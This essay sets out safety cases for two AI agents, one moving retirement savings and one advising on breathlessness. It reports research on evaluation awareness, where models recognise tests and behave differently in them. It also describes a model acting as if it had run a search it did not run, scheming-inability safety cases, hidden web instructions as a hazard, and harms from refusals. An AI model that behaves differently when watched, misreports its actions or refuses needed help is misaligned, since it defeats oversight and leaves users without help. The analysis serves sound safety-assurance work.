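An infusion pump works the same whether or not an engineer is watching. Somebody can design a machine to behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut emissions until it was over. A language model may recognise a test even though nobody designed it to, which researchers call *test awareness* or evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, the test results are misleading. Monitoring the model in real use may not make up for this, because several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

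Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

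The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models is a small sample. Still, the agent could make a similar mistake in Task A, ignoring a genuine tax notice on a practice website because it looks like planted text. In Task B, it might instead take a neatly written case for an exam question and answer it more carefully than it would answer "bit puffed today, probably the heat".

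Test awareness weakens the arithmetic of clean tests. In the worst case, an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognise reveal anything about real use. If it recognises a share *a* of *n* clean tests, and those are otherwise like the rest, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in use rises from 3/*n* to

3/[(1 − *a*)*n*].

After 30,000 tests without a failure, the maker could claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 if the agent recognised none of them as tests. The maker could claim only a rate below one in 1,000 if the agent recognised 90% of them, and below one in 100 if it recognised 99%.

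The higher figures are plausible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 27% of runs designed to provoke scheming, 1.2% of runs designed to provoke cheating on a task, and none of the ordinary tests of ability.

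The same researchers, at OpenAI, propose a fix that uses real conversations. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then count the misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, and the company can check the forecast after release. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

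Individual forecasts can still be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2, about 21 times as often. If a maker's forecast of one wrong payout in 10,000 transfers were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be about one in 480.

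Websites make the simulation harder because they respond to what the agent does. For programming work, OpenAI had another model imitate the responses to an agent's actions, using the original log, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitation was made without this material. A maker would need similar material for each retirement plan's website. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that small inconsistencies in simulated responses can still reveal a test, and that newer models are better at spotting them.

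This repair also requires real people's conversations about their health and money, which a new product doesn't have and an outside assessor usually can't obtain. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Like any sample, real conversations can miss rare failures.

OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to heed warnings more often in real use, so a maker can still use such a test to compare an update with the previous version. But a safety case has to show more than which version is better. Anthropic responds to test awareness by keeping parallel lines of argument, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In Task A, one such line rests on the software that blocks unwanted payouts, because ordinary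 code applies the same rule whether or not the transfer is real. Task B has no such block for bad advice, so its case depends much more on supervised use with real patients.

### Separate users, separate failures

A maker can plan for many small failures if they happen independently, but an agent's users share a model, instructions and often the same websites. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose an unsafe action because of the same fault. When one cause makes several things fail together, safety engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. McDermid and colleagues suggest using this idea to judge AI guardrails, and it applies equally well to an agent's users.

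In this invented example, an agent handles a million retirement transfers, and the agent's maker has promised to repay the $3,600 in additional tax that results from each wrong payout. The average number of wrong payouts in every row is 100, or one in 10,000 transfers.

| How the failures arise | Chance | Users affected | Cost to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | They happen all the time | About 100, and almost never more than 130 | About $360,000 |
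| A plan with 10,000 users changes its website, and the agent misreads it | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $36 million |
| An update makes the agent misread every form | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | $3.6 billion |

A safety case that gives only the average can't distinguish a routine expense from a bankruptcy.

Giving many users the same advice can do harm even when each recommendation is sound on its own. If an agent advised a million users with $180,000 each to put 1% into the same small company, they would try to buy $1.8 billion of its shares. If $50 million of those shares normally trade each day, that is 36 days of trading. The early buyers would push up the price for the later ones, and advice to sell would push it down again. An expert who reviewed one user's portfolio might see nothing wrong with a 1% holding.

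The maker could add up its recommendations and cap the total for each investment. Some users would then get their second-best option because of what other people had bought. Recommending broad funds would reduce the problem with less disadvantage to users, since these funds spread money over many companies.

Regulators can ground a fleet of aircraft that shares a defect. Authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash, in March 2019, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. This was expensive for airlines, but they could fly many of the passengers on other aircraft.

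Grounding an agent could leave users partway through a transaction. If the agent starts 1,000 retirement transfers a day and each takes three weeks, about 21,000 are in progress when it stops. Some users would have money sitting uninvested in a new account. Others might have received a payout by mistake and have only part of the 60 days left to roll it over, with no agent to remind them. If the agent gives health advice, many people would need an alternative at once. If OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from answering health questions and only 1% of the 300 million people who ask them each week called a nurse instead, helplines would receive three million extra calls a week.

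OpenAI has paused an agent on a much smaller scale. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A pause is much easier when the users are employees and the agent is not partway through transferring someone's pension.

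A maker could prepare to shut off one function at a time. In Task A, it could stop new transfers while the agent continued to track those already under way. In Task B, it could stop the agent from telling anyone to wait but let it keep sending people to emergency care. Before a transfer begins, the maker could also give each user a list of unfinished steps and the plan's telephone number. These measures won't help much unless the maker also pays for people to answer questions when the agent stops.

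An agent's maker can limit the damage from a shared fault in advance by releasing each new version slowly. The number of users exposed is roughly the number of tasks per day multiplied by the days until somebody notices the fault. At 1,000 transfers a day, a fault that shows up only after 14 days reaches up to 14,000 users, compared with 1,400 if the maker gives the new version only 100 transfers a day. The other users have to wait for any improvements. Running two developers' models for different users would also limit the spread, but it would roughly double the testing, and the two models might still make the same mistake.

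### Agreement about harm

The maker of an infusion pump can take for granted that an overdose is harmful, but with an agent, people may disagree about whether an outcome is harmful. In Task A, the hazard analysis treats retirement money outside a retirement account as dangerous, but a user who is about to lose their home may want to take the money out. In Task B, a user with advanced cancer may have decided against any more hospital stays.

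Habli defines AI safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk of harm, and argues that a maker has to ask who finds a risk acceptable and in light of what other considerations. He thinks the people affected, or representatives they trust, should help decide. He also warns against safety measures that unjustly limit personal freedom or worsen existing inequalities.

An agent that refuses to help can also do harm, but that harm rarely appears in its maker's records. Suppose 100 of the people who ask an agent about breathlessness are having an emergency. With the agent's advice, 20 of them delay dangerously, and with no advice, 30 would. If the agent refuses to discuss breathlessness, its maker has no bad answers to report, but ten more people delay. If those people call a nurse instead and only ten of them delay, refusing is safer. To know which is true, the maker has to find out what people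 do after a refusal, for example by adding a third group to the trial against the nurse helpline.

A safety case could settle what counts as harm by judging the agent against the user's informed goals. The user has to live with the result and may know things that no record contains. Doctors and financial advisers already work partly this way, through informed consent and suitability. But the agent would have to explain a lot for the user's goals to be informed. If the user in Task A needs $50,000 in cash, the agent would have to explain that taking out all $180,000 would normally cost $18,000 in additional tax, while taking out only $50,000 would cost $5,000, with income tax on top in both cases.

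This approach is weak because an agent can influence a user's goals or misunderstand them, as the AI advisers that Takayanagi and colleagues tested sometimes did. A maker could also defend almost any bad outcome by claiming the user had wanted it. Testers would have no fixed answer to grade against unless they specified what each test user wanted.

Fixed minimum protections avoid some of these problems. An assessor can test whether the agent ever sends money to an account the user doesn't own, without knowing the user's plans. Minimum protections also help people who are too ill, frightened or hurried to explain what they want, as many who ask about breathlessness may be. A maker with millions of users can't confirm that each has understood every risk.

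But a fixed rule will be wrong for some users. One proposed control for Task A requires users to request a cash payout themselves. This is a small inconvenience for most people, but a blind user may rely on the agent because the plan's website doesn't work with a screen reader. Habli warns about this kind of inequality. The maker would have to offer another way to request the payout, such as a phone call with staff.

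An agent can combine fixed protections with deference to the user's goals. Fixed protections make most sense where almost every informed user would want them, or where a mistake is hard to undo. The agent would always show the tax before a payout, put the signs of an emergency before any reassurance, and hold a refill when the user has a new symptom. It could follow the user's goals on how much investment risk to take, whether to withdraw cash, and whether to go to hospital once the user has heard why it might be necessary.

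This division means the user faces more questions, and the safety case would need evidence that people understood the answers. A user who writes "I know, but I'm not going to hospital" may have made a considered choice or may be too frightened to go, and the agent may have only that message to judge by.

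## What would a safety case for one task look like?

A maker that limits its agent to one task, such as the retirement transfer in Task A, still has to turn its tests, rules and trials into an argument. Two published patterns offer ways to structure that argument.

### Two patterns to start from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, offers one pattern, which divides the case for a whole system into linked modules. (BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".) An ethics module sets out who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. A system module covers hazards and risk controls, both within and outside the conditions the designers planned for. Separate modules beneath it cover single-purpose and general-purpose models.

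The general-purpose module connects research on frontier models to the safety of a particular product. The maker goes through the model's worrying abilities and argues that each either can't lead to an unacceptable outcome or has a control that reduces the risk. In Task A, one of these abilities would be following instructions hidden in a web page. The maker would link it to the system module's hazard of retirement money ending up in a stranger's account, and to the software that blocks such a payment.

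A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model usually can't change and retrain the model to correct a fault, as the makers of a single-purpose module can. One of the York examples is a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended a large, sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers added a penalty for such changes, altered one of the inputs and retrained the system, and the figure fell to 8%.

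In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types, and combined the types into four reusable patterns for individual claims. Two suit Task A. In one, the maker claims that a system is at least as safe as a named alternative, which helps when nobody can define the right answer. In the other, the maker claims that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The review also found that people who claim a system is no worse than a baseline often don't say how safe the baseline is, or how much worse would be too much.

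Neither paper reports a full case for a deployed agent. Habli and colleagues illustrate their modules with separate examples and call for case studies on actual systems. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a pilot system for scoring bids for government contracts, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between the reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people. That difference is less than half a bid, and the measure doesn't detect mistakes that both reviewers make.

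The closest precedent is *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), which develops a method for building safety cases in GSN and applies it to a conversational agent that National Health Service hospitals already use. The agent's task is much closer to giving the advice in Task B than to transferring savings.

### A case for Task A

A top claim has to be narrow enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, recommends that the claim name the system and model versions, the tasks and tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. The outline below specifies most of these for the fictional agent, at the level where it acts after approval.

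Each item of evidence is marked "available" if it is already public, "obtainable" if the named study could produce it, or "not obtainable" if no known method could. Since the agent is fictional, evidence about its own behaviour is obtainable at best.

The top claim is that version 1 of the agent, running on one fixed version of a model, is acceptably safe for moving and investing a former employee's retirement savings, with the user approving each step first. "Acceptably safe" means that the agent puts money in the wrong place in at most one transfer in 10,000, and that its recommended investments are suitable at least as often as those of human advisers.

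**Context.**

- Users: adults under 60 in the United States who left the employer before the year they turned 55.
- Accounts: the whole balance of a plan on the maker's list, all of it untaxed and with no outstanding loan, going to an individual retirement account in the user's name.
- Sums: up to $10,000 until the agent passes the release gate for small transfers, then up to $200,000.

**Argument.** Sub-claims 1 to 4 each deal with one of the four hazards from the hazard analysis. Sub-claim 5 covers changes to the agent.

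1. **Right transfer type.** The old plan pays the new account directly instead of paying the user.
   - Evidence: tax rules that define a direct transfer (available); a line-by-line review of the blocking software, 30,000 practice transfers and 3,000 in shadow mode (obtainable).
   - Assumption: the software holds a correct copy of each listed plan's form.
   - Strongest defeater: a plan changes its form overnight. *Answered*, because the software blocks any form that doesn't match its copy.
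2. **Right amount and payee.** The whole balance reaches an account the user owns.
   - Evidence: published tests in which agents make payment errors (available, and against the claim); a comparison of both accounts after 10,000 small live transfers (obtainable).
   - Assumption: both companies' records are correct.
   - Strongest defeater: the checking software relies on the same misleading screen as the agent. *Answered for the payee* if the new provider confirms the owner directly, and *partly for the amount*, which changes with the market until the plan sells the investments.
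3. **Suitable investment.** The recommended fund suits the user's circumstances.
   - Evidence: the fund's fees and holdings (available); a randomised study of people moving real savings, with advisers judging the results blind (obtainable); proof from investment returns (not obtainable).
   - Assumption: the user has described their finances fully.
   - Strongest defeater: the user doesn't mention a debt or a planned house purchase. *Not answered*.
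4. **Safe refusal.** The agent turns away requests outside the context, abandons no transfer halfway and gives the user's account details to nobody who doesn't need them.
   - Evidence: published tests in which models accept off-task requests (available, and against the claim); an attempt by security testers to make the agent reach any website except the two it needs, and interviews with users it turned away (both obtainable); a complete list of what users might ask (not obtainable).
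   - Assumption: staff answer the telephone when the agent stops.
   - Strongest defeater: the agent stops after the plan has sold the investments but before the money arrives. *Partly answered* by giving the user a list of unfinished steps and a number to call.
5. **Safe after updates.** Sub-claims 1 to 4 remain true when the model, instructions, tools or websites change.
   - Evidence: a repeat of the practice transfers, a comparison of old and new versions on the same cases, and a slow release (obtainable); proof that an update has changed nothing outside the tests (not obtainable).
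   - Assumption: the supplier keeps the old version running during the retest.
   - Strongest defeater: the supplier changes the model without notice. *Answered only* if the contract guarantees a fixed version.

The whole case also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real transfers as in practice ones. An agent that can tell when it is being tested might not, which weakens every sub-claim, but 1 and 2 less than the others because ordinary software checks the form.

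### Why the limits are so narrow

The exclusions in the context remove hazards that would otherwise need separate evidence. For example, someone who leaves a job in or after the year they turn 55 can usually take money from that employer's plan without the 10% additional tax. If they move the money to an individual retirement account, they lose this exemption until age 59½, so an agent could harm them even if it carried out the transfer correctly.

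Some plans hold both untaxed savings and Roth savings, on which the user has already paid tax. The two kinds normally go to separate accounts, so Task A is limited to untaxed savings to spare the agent from dividing the money between them. In *Bank-World* (2026), four models made 1,600 attempts at tasks in two simulated banks, and a recurring failure was dividing a correct total wrongly among the recipients. A check of the total would miss this error in a mixed plan. Some agents in the same tests made payments while approval was still pending, so in Task A, software outside the model should hold the form until it has a record of the user's approval.

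Sub-claim 1 also depends on a date. If the plan does pay the user by mistake, somebody has to work out when the 60 days end. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested models on banking rules with different harnesses (the software and instructions around a model). In every harness, agents correctly handled only 67% to 71% of cases about withdrawing from a credit agreement, where the rule requires counting 14 days from the day after signing. Adding a second model as a reviewer made no difference, plausibly because it miscounted in the same way. A few lines of ordinary code can count the 60 days correctly every time.

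The same tests matter for sub-claim 5, because a model's compliance with the rules changed with the harness even though the model stayed the same. Deciding what to retest after an update would be easier if the model came with its own safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent, and finds that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model. Frontier developers don't currently supply these.

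### Does the case hold together?

Each practice transfer tests sub-claims 1 and 2 at once. After 30,000 transfers without an error, the maker can be 95% confident that the two kinds of error together occur in at most one transfer in 10,000. Sub-claims 3, 4 and 5 need separate evidence. If the maker is 95% confident of each, the case has four 5% chances of being wrong, and the maker can count on only 80% confidence in the whole. To reach 95% overall, it would need 98.75% confidence in each part, which would take about 44,000 error-free transfers instead of 30,000.

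The checks leave some questions unanswered. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) treats each type of check as covering part of what an agent does, and recommends listing what remains unchecked. In Task A, the blocking software checks the form and the balance comparison checks where the money went. Neither shows whether the user should have left the savings in the old plan, which may charge lower fees. The maker could add that question to the advisers' review under sub-claim 3.

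The unanswered defeater under sub-claim 3 is more serious. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't yet scheme against their developers. The company listed defeaters to its own case but said the case would still hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable, and the reviewers concluded that nobody can accept such risks while the defeaters remain unresolved. By that standard, the case for Task A fails as written.

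The maker can fix the safety case by narrowing its top claim. The user would choose a fund before the transfer starts, and the agent would buy only that fund. Asking afterwards would be riskier, because the money would sit in cash until the user replied. If the fund earned five percentage points more than cash, a year's delay would cost $9,000 on $180,000, more than the $3,600 additional tax on a wrong payout. The narrower claim is much easier to support, but the user gets no help with choosing a fund, which may be the hardest decision.

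### What changes for Task B

Most of the structure also applies to the question about breathlessness, but three of the five sub-claims need new content and the case needs a sixth sub-claim.

| Sub-claim in Task A | In Task B | Evidence compared with Task A |
|---|---|---|
| Right transfer type | Changes: the agent doesn't advise waiting in an emergency | Weaker: no software can reliably block a wrong answer |
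| Right amount and payee | Changes: the refill is for the right medicine and dose, and waits if there is a new symptom | Similar, if the medication list is current |
| Suitable investment | Changes: the advice fits the patient's history | Stronger: a diagnosis often follows within days |
| Safe refusal | Carries over, but a refusal must still give the signs of an emergency | Weaker: a user who gives up may get no care |
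| Safe after updates | Carries over | Weaker: the maker may have to repeat a trial with patients |
| None | New: users act on the advice in time | Obtainable only from the large trial against a nurse helpline |

Task B has the better precedent in Dora, an agent made by Ufonia that phones patients before and after operations. *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (Joselowitz, 2026), a Ufonia engineer's account, reports about 200,000 calls across 20 British hospitals. Ufonia tries Dora on simulated patients, then in user tests, then with real patients, first under supervision and later with monitoring. The company links every call, prompt version and test result to the hazard it concerns, which is the record a safety case needs.

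*MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the hazard analysis and tests behind this work. A team that included a clinician and a safety specialist listed 17 kinds of patient input, 28 behaviours expected of the agent and 40 hazardous scenarios. The researchers then used one language model to play patients and another to judge the conversations. On 240 synthetic conversations, the best judge model caught 99.9% of the hazardous ones, compared with 95% for clinicians, but it also wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. Another language model had planted the hazards, and those that arise naturally may be harder to spot.

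The simulated patients are a weaker part of the evidence. Joselowitz reports that in three of four sets of conversations, a majority of people found the simulated patients more realistic than real ones. But a simulated patient can sound real and still disclose an old heart attack that a real patient forgets to mention. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would do. Dora also has an advantage over the agent in Task B, because the hospital already knows which operation each patient is having.

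Updates need more care in Task B as well. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions under different conditions, such as with reliable or conflicting evidence. Safety varied more with the conditions than with the model family, and greater accuracy didn't reliably bring greater safety. The agent's maker should therefore repeat the emergency cases after changing how the agent retrieves a user's health records, even if the model is the same.

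### What the evidence supports today

The verdicts below apply to current agents with the controls described for each task. "Trial" means a staged trial in which a qualified person checks the agent's work.

| Level | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Yes, with links to the official tax rules | Yes, if the signs of an emergency come first |
| Recommend | Yes for a direct transfer within the stated context; not yet for a fund | Yes for advice to get care today; no for advice to wait, unless a nurse confirms it |
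| Prepare | Trial only, after clean practice and shadow runs | Trial only, and no refill request while a new symptom is unexplained |
| Act after approval | Not yet, though the missing evidence on transfers is obtainable | Trial only, for refills that a physician or pharmacist reviews; not for this user |
| Act alone | No | No |

In Task A, the boundary between recommending and preparing depends mostly on tests that nobody has published for retirement transfers. A large company could run these tests within months, and the results could quickly change the verdict on preparing and sending a form. The verdict on choosing a fund will take longer because the tests for it require real investors and human judges.

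In Task B, the evidence supports only part of one level, because current tests are too small to rule out frequent mistakes in telling people to wait. For the 50-year-old user, the evidence supports an agent that tells them to request a direct transfer and shows which option to choose on the form. It also supports an agent that tells them to see a clinician about the breathlessness today and holds the refill until then.
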